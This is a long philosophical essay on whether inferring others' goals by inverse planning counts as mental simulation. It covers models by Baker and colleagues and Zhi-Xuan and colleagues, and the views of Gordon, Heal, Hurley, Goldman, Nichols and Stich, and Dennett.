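The correct values spread outwards from the goal and reach the agent's square last. A person at the far end of a real corridor would more naturally start planning from where she is. The computation also covers squares the agent will never enter. When it finishes, it has found the best action from every square, and the model has the agent follow this complete solution from its first step.

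An agent might conceivably think like this, but the model would make the same predictions if the agent didn't. It gives the same probabilities for someone who works out the route, someone who follows it from habit and someone who reads a sign. It also doesn't represent an agent halfway through a decision. It treats a poor step as random noise in choosing an action, and cannot represent an agent that stopped thinking too soon.

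### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model that does represent this. One of their test domains is a maze with locked doors, keys that each work once, and three coloured gems, one of which the agent wants. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It needed to collect two other keys first, so the plan fails and the agent cannot undo the mistake. An observer can explain the mistake by assuming that the agent didn't look far enough ahead.

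Their simulated agent alternates between planning and acting:

1. If its current plan covers the situation it is in, it takes the next action in the plan without further thought.
2. If the plan has run out, or the agent is in a situation the plan did not anticipate, it draws a random search budget, the largest number of states it will examine.
3. It searches from its present state with a randomised version of A*, a standard search algorithm. Each state gets a score f = c + h, where c is the cost of reaching it and h is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The agent chooses which state to examine next with a probability proportional to exp(−f ÷ γ), so it favours low scores, and a larger γ makes the search more random.
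4. When the search ends, it adds the route to the last state it selected to its plan, and starts acting again.

The budget depends on how persistent the agent is. After examining each state, the agent may continue or move closer to giving up. With the settings for the main tests, the average budget is 38 states, and very short or very long searches are rare. Because the budget is limited, the agent can set off on a partial plan that leads to a dead end.

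To infer the goal, the observer's program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. For example, the agent might want the blue gem and intend to fetch the nearest key and open the first door. When the program observes a new movement, it extends the hypotheses, running a new search only for those whose plans have run out or no longer fit the situation. It then gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the movement well. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight assigned to hypotheses with that goal. The program can also drop unlikely hypotheses, bring back a discarded goal, or revise a plan from the point where it diverged from what the agent did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this method Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

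With this method, the observer does not have to solve the whole problem in advance for every possible goal. Solving it that way is feasible in a small maze, but one of the test domains, in which an agent attacks computer servers, has about 10³⁰ possible states.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at every sixth step of ten paths through the maze of doors and gems. Six paths were inefficient or ended in failure. SIPS's inferences correlated with the average judgements at 0.89, while those of a baseline that combined value iteration with the softmax rule, much like the planner of Baker and colleagues, reached 0.51. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. People and SIPS then switched to blue, but the baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability. Under the softmax rule, undoing a step is a fairly likely slip, so turning back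 was only weak evidence that the agent wanted a different gem.

SIPS did less well on accuracy alone. The table shows the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal highest after a quarter and after three quarters of the path. The domains were the maze, the servers, a taxi carrying a passenger, and an agent stacking lettered blocks into a word.

| Domain | SIPS, at ¼ | Baseline, at ¼ | SIPS, at ¾ | Baseline, at ¾ |
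|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Block words | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Server attacks | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

SIPS was ahead early on in three of the four domains, but the baseline was ahead in all four by the later point. The baseline had an unrealistic advantage, because it received the paths beforehand and could concentrate its computation on the states that mattered. Without the paths, it did no better than chance in the maze of doors and gems, even after 250,000 state updates, while SIPS examined about 2,100 states there. SIPS also had an advantage, because the inefficient paths came from the same kind of agent program that it assumes, with the same settings. A fairer test used paths from five human volunteers. After three quarters of each path, SIPS ranked the true goal highest in 79% of the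 maze problems and 73% of the word problems.

The stages of this computation represent stages of the agent's thinking. For example, a hypothesis in SIPS can represent an agent that has searched only as far as the first door. SIPS therefore simulates deliberation in the forward-run sense, whether or not it does so accurately. The experiments provide little evidence about whether people actually plan this way. The pilot study, which had only eight observers, tested whether they expect such planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the agent model as a reasonable approximation, similar to "our intuitive theories of other people's minds".

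On the paths that the agent program generated, SIPS also came close to being process-driven in Goldman's sense, because it ran the same planning program that had produced the behaviour, from the same starting position. But every step of that program was also explicit knowledge about how such agents plan, so a simulation can be both theory-driven and process-driven.

### The light ray and the moving dot

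The three-line argument that inverse planning is simulation relied on the premise that working out someone's plan is simulating their planning. But a predictor can compute the best route for a target that does no planning, and may predict its behavior very well, even though there is no planning to simulate.

Light bends at the surface when it passes from air into water. A physicist can predict where it enters the water by finding the path that takes the least time. (Strictly, the rule picks out paths whose travel time barely changes when the path shifts slightly, but here that is the quickest path.) Suppose a lamp is 1 metre above a pool, and a coin lies 1 metre below the surface and 2 metres to the side. Light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water. A straight line from lamp to coin would enter the water 1 metre along and take 10.99 nanoseconds. The quickest path enters 1.27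 metres along and takes 10.88 nanoseconds, so the ray enters there. The physicist finds this path by comparing alternatives, although the light doesn't choose between them.

The least-time calculation needs both ends of the path before it can start, so it isn't a forward run. A physicist could instead send the ray from the lamp at a given angle and bend it at the surface with Snell's law, which relates the angles on either side to the two speeds. That forward run would give the same path without comparing any alternatives. Value iteration resembles the least-time calculation in that it starts with the goal fixed. The forward run begins only when the model uses the resulting values to move the agent step by step.

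When a dot on a screen travels round a wall towards a square marked B, an observer who plans a route to B for it will predict its next steps well. But the dot itself does no planning, because its positions come from a stored list. The circles in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues were dots of this sort, although participants were told that these were intelligent aliens.

The observer's predictions would be just as accurate if nobody had designed the dot's path. The list could have come from a program that generates paths at random, and this one could have happened to go neatly round the wall to B. The accuracy of the predictions therefore doesn't show that the observer is simulating a designer. The participants may well be simulating the deliberation of an imaginary alien, much as a meteorologist can simulate the weather on an imaginary planet, but that doesn't mean the dot deliberates.

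The two cases differ when circumstances change. If someone moves the wall, the planner's prediction will fail, because the dot follows a fixed list of positions and will go straight through the wall. If someone replaces the water with glass, the least-time calculation will still give the right path once the physicist has put in the new speed. This kind of robustness does not show that a target deliberates. A person would also find a new route round a new wall, but optimising can predict a light ray's path in any number of new arrangements, and the ray does not deliberate.

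In both cases the predictor searches for the best option, but that alone does not show that it is simulating anyone's planning. The woman running for the bus probably does some planning. A model that computes her best route simulates her running, but it simulates her planning only if the stages of its computation correspond to the stages of her planning.

### Why simulation theorists ask for more

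Inverse planning is simulation in the sense of running a model forward. It derives behaviour step by step from a goal and a situation, and the version by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also derives the agent's partial plans. A method that only looks up which actions have accompanied which goals in the past doesn't do this. Simulation theorists want a stricter definition because this one doesn't distinguish inverse planning from the theory-theory.

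The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to defining mental simulation by resemblance alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she considered someone who pictures what another person sees. The mental image might resemble the other person's visual experience, and have the function of resembling it, even if the mind produced the image from a body of information about vision, as a computer simulation would. A definition based on resemblance would count this as mental simulation, even though it is exactly the kind of process the theory-theory describes. The encyclopedia adds the case of Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who knows so much about vision that she can produce the image by reasoning alone. Hurley's own definition excludes this case because Rosanna's visual system plays no part in producing the image.

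The same example works for planning. If Rosanna had never made a decision herself but had memorised the agent program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, she could work through it by hand for the woman in the street, including the limited planning budget, and arrive at a half-finished plan to run for the bus. She would be simulating the woman's deliberation in the forward-run sense, using only a theory. If the program matched human planning more closely, she would only have a better theory.

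Simulation theorists care about which processes produce the steps. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) describes them as claiming that the processes behind the observer's thinking on his own behalf also drive the simulation. A computer running an inverse-planning model does no such thinking, unless the same planner also chooses the computer's actions.

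## Simulation as reuse of one's own planner

An onlooker who watches the woman run for the bus has a mechanism in his own head that plans how he catches buses. He simulates her in the reuse sense if he runs that same mechanism on her inputs to explain or predict what she does. A theory theorist cannot accept this sense as easily as the forward-run sense, because on the theory-theory the onlooker uses information about planning and need not run his own planner.

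Simulation theorists have proposed definitions precise enough to check against a particular model.

### Resemblance, reuse or both

Under the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects, such as its content or causal role. But resemblance is symmetric, so if the onlooker's imagined decision to run resembles the woman's real one, hers also resembles his, even though she is not simulating him. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions by resembling the other. Imagined decisions plausibly have that function, whereas a real decision has the function of getting someone to act.

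Hurley defines simulation by the mechanisms that produce the two states. A mechanism is a physical structure, such as a part of the brain. A person uses a mechanism when it does its primary job and reuses it when it does some other job. The onlooker's state simulates the woman's if she uses a mechanism to produce hers and he reuses a mechanism of the same type to produce his.

Goldman objected that reuse isn't enough for simulation. Suppose Lisa is looking at a banana while a man pictures the Golden Gate Bridge. He is reusing the same type of mechanism she is using, but his image is unrelated to what she sees. Philosophers including Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft therefore require a simulating state both to resemble its target and to come from reuse.

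The definitions give different verdicts on four ways of predicting the woman's run:

| Predictor | Resemblance | Reuse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop that runs an inverse-planning model and nothing else | Yes | No | No |
| Rosanna, who works out the plan from theory alone | Yes | No | No |
| An onlooker who gives his own planner the goal of catching the bus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An onlooker who gives his own planner the goal of reaching a letter box | No | Yes | No |

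The laptop passes the first test only if its computed plan can count as a mental state, since all three definitions apply to mental states. Even then, it fails the second test because it has no decisions of its own to make. Rosanna does make decisions, but she does not use her own planner here.

The last row matters because an inverse planner plans for every goal it considers. In a maze with three possible goals, two of the planner's three runs produce plans that the agent doesn't have. On the combined definition, those two runs simulate the planning of anyone who did have those goals, but not the agent's planning. The encyclopedia defends a similar consequence, that Napoleon's mental image of an apple in 1815 simulates someone's seeing an apple yesterday.

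Goldman calls trying out hypotheses about someone's mental states "generate-and-test". *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control* (Herschbach, 2008) points out that neither generating the hypotheses nor testing them against what the person did is itself simulation.

Hurley's definition also has an odd result for machines. A delivery robot might reuse the planner it steers with to predict what pedestrians will do. But its chips and a pedestrian's brain are different types of physical structure, so by this definition the robot doesn't simulate the pedestrian, though it could simulate another robot of the same make.

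### Two planners that follow the same rules

Heal uses an imagined case to argue that a definition of simulation should make no claim about mechanisms. As the encyclopedia presents the case, a mind has one mechanism that turns real beliefs and desires into decisions, and a second that follows exactly the same logical principles but turns imagined beliefs and desires into imagined decisions. The onlooker would use one planner to get to his own bus and a duplicate to work out what the woman will do. The duplicate would give the same answer as the original in every street and maze, but it wouldn't count as simulating under the reuse and combined definitions, because the onlooker isn't reusing anything.

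In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal compares a mind that someone can "unhook" from action with a spare mind that he carries for predicting others. Stich and Nichols had proposed that the theory-theory is correct if people predict others with a tacit theory stored outside their system for practical reasoning. By that criterion, only the spare mind counts as a theory. Heal agrees that this gives theory-theorists and simulation theorists something to disagree about, but she doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on it.

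Currie and Ravenscroft prefer a single mechanism because it is the simpler hypothesis and because people's imagined decisions draw on their real beliefs. In Gordon's example, a man at home who imagines footsteps in the basement relies on what he really believes about intruders. A second mechanism without access to his beliefs couldn't explain this, but two planners could draw on the same beliefs.

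Heal may be right that little in philosophy depends on the number of planners, but the number would make a difference to what people do. An injury to a person's own planner should also change their predictions about others if there is only one planner, but could leave those predictions intact if a duplicate planner makes them. Research on vision has produced similar evidence. The encyclopedia cites patients with left neglect, who do not perceive the left half of the space in front of them and also leave out the left half of a space they imagine, which suggests that seeing and visualising share a mechanism. A comparable finding for planning would be that people who had lost a specific planning ability expected others to fail in the same way. For imagined beliefs, the encyclopedia says that direct evidence of a shared mechanism is scarce, and it relies instead on an argument from economy.

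### The test that Baker and colleagues proposed

Near the end of their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues allow that their models fit either the theory account or the simulation account. On the theory account, the observer chooses among the goals that could have produced the behaviour by using prior knowledge of what this sort of agent prefers. On the simulation account, the observer inverts the planning mechanism used in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent builds a model of its world and plans ahead within it.

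The paper's introduction is closer to a simulation account than this passage is. In it, Baker and colleagues propose that people infer goals by running in reverse "the same kinds of cognitive machinery" that they use to plan their own actions. But that description would also fit Heal's two planners, since they would be machinery of the same kind.

Baker and colleagues suggested distinguishing the two readings by measuring the observers' own policies, meaning how likely they are to take each action in each situation. Researchers could have people steer through a maze towards each goal, record how often they take each step, and use these frequencies in Bayes' rule in place of the softmax probabilities. They could then test whether the result predicts how the same people interpret someone else's path.

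In the earlier worked example, an agent at a fork goes left although a gap in the wall offers a shortcut to B on the right. The standard model gave goal A a probability of 0.77. Suppose we test two observers, Ann and Ben, and both go left on 88% of their own trips to A, as the model predicts. Ann often overlooks gaps, so she also goes left on 60% of her trips to B. Ben rarely overlooks them and goes left on only 5% of his.

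| Policy in Bayes' rule | Going left to reach A | Going left to reach B | Probability of A after a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Ann's own | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ben's own | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If Ann's judgement is close to 0.59 and Ben's is close to 0.95, they are probably each inverting their own planning. If both are close to 0.77, they more likely share a theory about how agents choose.

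The 2009 experiments could not make this comparison because participants watched and rated the circles but never steered one. Baker and colleagues left the test for future work. Gordon quotes from the same passage in 2025 but does not mention the test or any result from it.

Even a clear positive result would leave some room for argument. Ann may have noticed that she misses gaps and concluded that people in general do, in which case she would be applying a theory based on her own habits. She would also give the same answer if she used a duplicate planner with the same flaws. A negative result wouldn't be decisive either, since an observer can reuse her own planner and still correct for differences between herself and the agent. For example, if an experimenter tells Ann that the circle is an intelligent alien, she may plan more carefully for it than for herself.

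Researchers could reduce the first of these problems by changing how people plan during the study. For example, they could train Ann to spot gaps and then immediately ask her about other agents. If she reuses her planner, her judgements should change as soon as her own routes do. A theory she built up over years would probably change more slowly.

### Gordon's argument for reuse

Gordon argues for the simulation reading on other grounds. He set out the argument in a 2021 chapter, *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, and returned to it in 2025. It has five steps:

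1. People work out the intentions behind actions by inverse planning.
2. A brain that inverts a model or theory of planning isn't using its capacity to plan. It is doing "inverse plan-theorizing".
3. Reusing the brain's own planner would be enough to infer goals, and would save the cost of a theory.
4. So the brain reuses its own planner.
5. The inputs to that planner are the same for oneself and for others until an error forces a correction.

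The first step is common ground between Gordon and Baker and colleagues.

The second step is partly a decision about how to use words, but Gordon supports it with an analogy that Baker and colleagues had already drawn. Researchers often describe vision as "inverse graphics" because it works back from an image to the scene, whereas graphics produces an image from a scene. On this view, the brain perceives a scene by finding a hypothetical way of producing the image. Gordon writes that "analysis by synthesis is not analysis by a theory of synthesis", and concludes that inverse planning should likewise invert the real process that produces actions.

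The analogy with vision seems to favour the other side. Light reflected from objects produces the image on the retina. No part of the brain can do what the light does, so the brain has to use an internal model of how scenes produce images to find a scene that would have produced this one. As Baker and colleagues note, computer graphics also rests on mathematical models of image formation. If people understood actions in the way they see, they would invert a model of planning. Planning differs from optics in that the observer has a planner of his own, but this shows only that he could reuse it, and Gordon needs the third step to argue that he does.

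### Does economy show what brains do?

In his 2021 chapter, Gordon adds that reuse would give the planner more useful input, as well as saving the resources a theory would require. When people see a movement, their motor systems tend to echo it, so a reused planner could work on information already in the format of the person's own movements.

A theory theorist might reply that a theory can be simple. To predict that someone will walk round a puddle, an onlooker needs only the rule that people avoid puddles. Gordon thinks he probably got this rule by projecting his own wish to stay dry, rather than by watching people near puddles. He also describes a sprinter with a puddle in her lane, who can either lose time by going round it or run straight through. He knows no rule that predicts her choice, so he bases his prediction on how he would resolve his own competing desires, and the answer depends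 on whether it is a practice run or a real race.

The sprinter's behavior would be awkward to predict with a list of rules about puddles, but a theory of planning need not take that form. An inverse-planning model could assign different rewards to staying dry and finishing early, then compute the best action for a practice run and for a race. That computation is a general theory of choice, and it handles the new case without using the observer's own desires.

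Reusing one's own planner also saves less work than it seems to, since forward planning is only part of the task. Baker and colleagues stress that inferring goals is much harder than planning, because many goals fit the same behaviour. The observer needs strong prior knowledge of agents' mental states and must search through a great many combinations of them. He can use his own planner to work out what someone who wanted the bus would do, but not how likely a stranger is to want the bus. van Rooij, Haselager and Bekkering, commenting on Hurley's work, go further and deny that people can understand intentions by direct simulation at all, because the right goal depends so heavily on context. They regard this dependence as a major source of computational intractability. It is a problem for theory-based models too, so it doesn't favour the theory-theory, but it casts doubt on the claim that reuse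 "would be enough".

Brains also do not always use the fewest mechanisms possible. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that the brain has two kinds of system for choosing its own actions, one that plans with a model of the world and one that learns which actions lead to reward without such a model. If the brain has two systems for its own choices, it might also have a third for predicting other people's.

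Finally, Gallagher grants in *Reuse and body-formatted representations in simulation theory* that the reuse hypothesis is an interesting evolutionary account of how neural mechanisms adapt to new tasks, but objects that it does not explain how the mechanisms work. Evolution might have copied a planning mechanism for social use, and the copy could then have changed.

### Can one planner do both jobs at once?

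People can keep walking while they wonder where someone else is going, so Gordon infers that the planner probably works on other people's actions at the same time as it plans one's own. He cites evidence that watching a movement can interfere with making one, which he takes as a sign that the two tasks compete for the same or strongly overlapping neural resources.

However, two separate planners could also interfere with each other if they needed the same memory or attention, so overlap does not show that there is only one planner. A single planner might also switch rapidly between the two jobs. An onlooker walking along a clear pavement can follow a plan he has already made while his planner spends a moment on the woman. The agents in the model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do much the same when they carry out a partial plan without planning again.

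Herschbach analyses a computer model by Oztop, Wolpert and Kawato (2005) that shows in detail how reuse might work. The model covers only movements of visible body parts, such as reaching for an object. When the observer himself reaches for something, one part of the system extracts the relevant visual information, such as the distance from finger to target. A movement planner turns this information and the goal into a motor command. A forward model predicts what the movement will look like, so that the system can correct errors before visual feedback arrives.

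To interpret someone else's reach, the system uses the same parts differently:

1. It guesses the other person's goal and gives the planner that goal.
2. The planner produces a motor command, but the system blocks the command from reaching the observer's muscles.
3. The forward model predicts what the movement would look like, and the planner uses this prediction to produce the next command.
4. The system compares the predicted sequence with the movement that the observer sees. If they don't match, it guesses another goal and starts again.

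This system can use its planner for its own actions or to simulate someone else's, but not both at once, because it has to disconnect the planner from the muscles and from its normal visual input before using it on another person. An observer with this system who wanted to pick up a cup while watching another person reach would have to alternate between the tasks or have a second planner. Real brains may have some other arrangement, but a single planner needs some way to keep two goals and two sets of commands apart. This requirement is a further disadvantage to weigh against the reduced need for theory.

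Herschbach also warns against inferring too much from a shared mechanism. He uses Goldman's notion of simulation as replication, on which the observer represents the other person's mental process by going through a similar one. In this model, the goal state and the movement planner meet that standard, but the forward model doesn't, even though the observer also uses it for his own reaching. The forward model represents how the other person's arm will look, and a brain state can't replicate an arm. So if researchers find that a brain area is active both when people act and when they watch others act, they still have to work out what the area represents during watching.

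*Simulation trouble* raises a more basic objection. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as an instrument and pretend to be in someone else's situation, but the automatic response of neurons to a movement involves neither an instrument nor pretence. Gordon first described the inference as something a person does, by acting on a hypothesis in imagination, whereas the 2021 chapter describes computations in a neural system below the level of the person. Hurley's definition allows this because it requires reuse, not pretence. But anyone who thinks of simulation as deliberately imagining oneself in another's situation may feel that Gordon is now describing something else.

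### Could a theory also start from shared facts?

The fifth step in Gordon's argument concerns the planner's inputs. In his 2021 chapter, he considers three things the brain might do with its own beliefs and desires when it applies its planner to someone else. It could suspend them all, but it would lose useful information, since a puddle in the woman's path is usually a puddle for her too. It could keep them all and add nothing, but the onlooker could never understand anyone unlike himself. Or it could keep them and change them as needed.

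Gordon chooses the third option and calls its starting point agent-neutral coding. The planner's input is that there is a puddle in the path, with no label for who believes it. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the previous one and encodes only the differences.

The onlooker corrects the simulation by changing the planner's input. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle, the onlooker's brain removes the puddle from the input, and the man's route makes sense. A false belief requires adding an input as well as removing one. If someone has moved Alice's treasure from a chest to a cave while she was away, the onlooker's brain has to remove the fact that the treasure is in the cave and add an "as if" fact that it is still in the chest. The planner then plans a route to the chest, which is where Alice will look.

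Gordon thinks this extra step explains why nonhuman primates and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief. This is plausible, but it does not depend on reuse. Csibra and Gergely also hold that children explain actions by the facts before they can explain them by beliefs, and their teleological stance does not require the child to use her own planner.

As evidence that people start from their own inputs, Gordon cites a brain-imaging study by Tamir and Mitchell (2010). Participants judged whether strangers would, for example, enjoy winter sports. The more a participant's answer for the stranger differed from her own preference, the larger the response in her medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. This fits an account in which people begin with their own preferences and then adjust. But preferences are inputs to planning, so the result doesn't show which planner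 receives them.

Gordon's qualifications make the account more realistic but less simple. A hungry onlooker does not usually assume the woman is hungry. Gordon suggests that infants acquire "export prohibitions" that keep them from attributing their own pain, hunger and other bodily sensations to other people. He also thinks adults have ready-made adjustments for people they know and for kinds of people, so they often don't start from an uncorrected projection. Some of these adjustments may come from imagining oneself as the other person. It is harder to see how the prohibitions could, because they determine what goes into the simulation. They look more like knowledge about which states people share.

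Rebecca Saxe, who co-wrote the 2009 paper and is a critic of simulation theory, accepts much of the fifth step. In a 2020 message that Gordon quotes, she agrees that people explain most everyday actions by citing facts rather than beliefs, and what is valuable or good rather than desires. She treats explanations that mention mental states as exceptions or corrections.

Gordon replies that agent-neutral coding requires the simulation account. If one planner serves both uses, the facts carry over because the brain does nothing to change them. He admits that any theory could include a rule that interpretation starts from the interpreter's own world, but he thinks the rule would be "simply plastered onto" the theory.

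The 2009 models are a counterexample. They start from shared facts by leaving beliefs out, as Gordon says the brain does, and need no added rule about shared facts. Yet they can still be theories of rational action, as their designers intended.

The delivery robot could work in the same way. It might use one map of the pavement, with every puddle marked, both to steer and to predict what pedestrians will do. Its program for predicting pedestrians could still be quite different from the one that steers its wheels. Its predictions would automatically use the same facts as its steering, even though the robot did not reuse its planner to make them.

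So the fifth step could be entirely correct even if the fourth is false. A theory with shared facts would not automatically carry over the observer's own way of planning, such as Ann's habit of missing gaps. Baker and colleagues proposed a test for that carryover.

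## Co-cognition: working out what is rational by reasoning oneself

Jane Heal has an older argument that, unlike Gordon's, does not depend on which mechanism the brain uses to interpret other people. She argues that to predict what a rational person will conclude, an observer has to work out what it is rational to conclude, and he does that by thinking through the same question himself. If this is right, any account of mindreading that assumes rationality already relies on a kind of simulation.

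Heal (2009), in *Replication and Functionalism*, an essay that first appeared in 1986, called this the replicative strategy. She later renamed it co-cognition.

### From one thought to the next

Heal limits the argument to cases in which the observer already knows some of what another person thinks and wants to know what she will think next. Suppose a man's neighbour has a hospital appointment at nine tomorrow and has just heard that the bus drivers will be on strike. He wonders whether she will decide to book a taxi tonight. Applied to this case, Heal's argument runs as follows:

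1. He knows that his neighbour believes there will be no buses and that she has to be at the hospital by nine.
2. He assumes that she is rational in a weak sense, so that her thoughts will tend to follow the connections between the things she is thinking about.
3. He therefore needs to know what those connections are, such as whether a bus strike makes taxis hard to find.
4. No general theory of thinking lists them, so he has to think about strikes, taxis and hospitals, with the same skills he would use if the appointment were his own.
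5. He concludes that taxis will be scarce by eight and that it would be wise to book one tonight. He expects his neighbour to conclude the same.

The second step is slightly stronger than the argument needs, because the man and his neighbour only have to make the same connections between things, whether or not those connections are real. Nichols and Stich (1998) point out in *Rethinking Co-cognition* that two followers of the same false religion can predict each other's religious beliefs very well, although their thoughts don't follow any real connections.

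Most of the argument depends on the fourth step. Almost any fact could turn out to matter to the neighbour's decision. Her appointment might be by telephone, the hospital might run a minibus, or the taxi drivers might join the strike. Researchers in artificial intelligence have struggled with a version of this difficulty, the frame problem, which is how a reasoning system can find the facts that bear on a question without checking all the others. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal complains that theory theorists' examples are too simple for the problem to arise. A tacit theory that could handle realistic cases would have to include a solution to the frame problem, and children would have to acquire that solution very early.

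Heal grants that the man may well know quite a lot of theory, including the general truth that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thinks he can't use a theory to work out what these particular beliefs about strikes and appointments will lead to, given this particular wish to see a doctor.

### Why Heal calls it a priori

In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, Heal (2003) makes an a priori claim about how the abilities of a whole person are related. She distinguishes it from hypotheses about mechanisms inside the head, such as Goldman's.

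Heal models this claim on the ability to suppose something. If a man would infer from a bus strike that taxis will be scarce, he will also infer, when he merely supposes there is a strike, that taxis would be scarce. If he didn't, we would doubt that he was supposing a bus strike at all. Heal can make no sense of the idea that he has two separate theories, one about actual strikes and one about possible strikes. She thinks brain scans couldn't show that he has, even if they showed that different areas are active when he supposes and when he believes. Likewise, she thinks he uses his ability to think about strikes to work out what his neighbour will conclude about the strike, with some extra sophistication to keep track of whose thoughts they are.

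Heal calls a claim "a priori", as Nichols and Stich quote her, if people rely on it without hesitation and could not say in any detail how they would carry on without it. This is a weaker standard than mathematical proof. The lack of a theory of relevance supports Heal's claim in this sense, because without such a theory, a man who was not allowed to think about strikes would have no way to predict his neighbour's thoughts about them.

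But the argument needs the claim that nobody could have such a theory, not just that nobody has one, if it is to exclude a tacit theory that psychologists have yet to describe. Heal said in 1994 that she would not try to establish this stronger claim there. It also seems that a discovery could overturn it.

### Predicting thoughts one cannot understand

Nichols and Stich tried to find cases in which someone predicts another person's thoughts without being able to think about the subject of those thoughts. In their example, Pam belongs to an obscure New Age religion that Jack knows nothing about. Jack learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", but he can't tell whether she expects Sam to lose it. A friend then tells him that Pam also believes that bekongs always succeed unless a "kong" "debinates" their victim, and that kongs do not debinate people in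 Sam's condition. Jack can now predict that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, although the words still mean nothing to him.

Heal replied that Jack does understand words such as "unless", so he and Pam share at least the logical form of her thoughts. Nichols and Stich then invented Cam, whose sect has its own logical connectives, "blip" and "blap". Jack hears that anyone in the sect who has believed something of the form "p blip q" for more than three days comes to believe "blap q". He can then predict Cam's next belief without understanding any part of it.

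These cases show that someone can predict without co-cognition if he is given the right information. They are less damaging to the fourth step of Heal's argument, because Jack's friend had to pick out the few of Pam's beliefs that are relevant to the question. That would be hard for anyone who didn't understand the religion.

Nichols and Stich accept a modest version of Heal's thesis, that people commonly use co-cognition and would be lost without it, but they doubt that anyone has ever denied this. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (Stich and Nichols 1997) gives an example in which Stich wants to predict what answer Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. The obvious method is to do the sum himself, get 1,368, and expect Nichols to get the same. A theory theorist can recommend this method too. Nichols and Stich suggest that a person's theory of mind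 might contain the rule that other people usually believe what is true, and by following it he would use his own knowledge of arithmetic to predict the answer.

### What Dennett meant by "rational"

Heal's account requires other people to be rational in some sense, and so does Dennett's. An interpreter who takes Dennett's intentional stance attributes to a creature the beliefs it ought to have, and has to explain how any false belief came about.

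In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from 1981, Stich (2011) objected that people often reason badly and that others understand them perfectly well when they do. His example is a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer hands him 25 cents, and the boy gives back 11. A fully rational boy would have given back 13, so assuming that he is rational does not seem to explain what he did, yet any onlooker would say that he got the sum wrong.

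In *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), Goldman insisted that a philosophical account of interpretation has to be compatible with how people interpret others. He imagined a friend, Hannah, who has written a book. She believes every sentence in it, but she knows she makes mistakes, so she also believes that at least one sentence is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet a listener readily accepts that she holds them all and doesn't look for a more consistent set to attribute to her. Goldman took such cases to show that interpreters don't work by applying norms of logic, and he thought they simulate the person they are interpreting instead.

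In "Making Sense of Ourselves", his reply to Stich, Dennett denied that by rationality he meant perfect consistency or believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He used "rational" as "a general-purpose term of cognitive approval", without tying it to any fixed set of rules. Hannah can therefore count as rational, since most people would approve of her modesty. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, relaxed the standard in a more definite way, arguing that an agent needs only minimal rationality and can be imperfect at deduction.

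Dennett argued that everyday psychology has no precise account of the lemonade seller's error either. Perhaps the boy believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that lemonade costs 14 cents, or that he was handing over 13 cents. Each belief would explain the change he gave, but each would also lead us to expect other behaviour that he might not show. For example, he may point to the price on his own sign and do the subtraction correctly a moment later. Dennett was prepared to say that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which false belief the person had.

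Dennett also denied that the norms of rationality are independent of how people think. We find out what someone ought to conclude by consulting our considered judgements, which are themselves examples of human thinking. This reply brings him close to Heal, because an interpreter who has no set of rules for rationality and has to ask himself what makes sense in the circumstances is co-cognizing.

A standard this flexible may fit any result. Stich and Nichols make this complaint about Heal, who counts the use of short cuts, striking analogies and the intellectual habits of one's community as rational. They discuss an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two travellers share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour late for their flights. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Of the participants, 96% said Mr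 Tees would be more upset. The participants are probably right, but it isn't clear why his reaction would be more rational than Mr Crane's, since neither man could have done anything about it. Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal calls a reaction rational if people can predict it.

People also seem able to predict plain errors. In one problem, participants read that Linda is a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stich and Nichols report, from informal tests only, that observers are good at predicting this mistake. An observer who worked out the correct answer and attributed it to the participants would be wrong about most of them. An observer who was also tempted by the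 wrong answer would do better, but he would be relying on his similarity to the participants, not on their rationality.

One can accept that co-cognition has limits and still keep its link with rationality. *Simulation and Irrationality* defends Heal's theory this way, arguing that understanding deeply irrational people is different in kind from understanding each other in everyday life.

### Where someone has written the theory down

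The maze models of Baker and colleagues use a fixed standard of rationality. The step costs and the softmax rule determine how reasonable each move is before anyone observes what the agent does. If people's judgements differ from the model's predictions, the model is wrong about those judgements.

The fourth step of Heal's argument therefore fails for mazes. Only the squares, walls, costs and goal bear on the agent's choice, and a short program can derive the best route from them without the general understanding that a person uses to reason about a bus strike.

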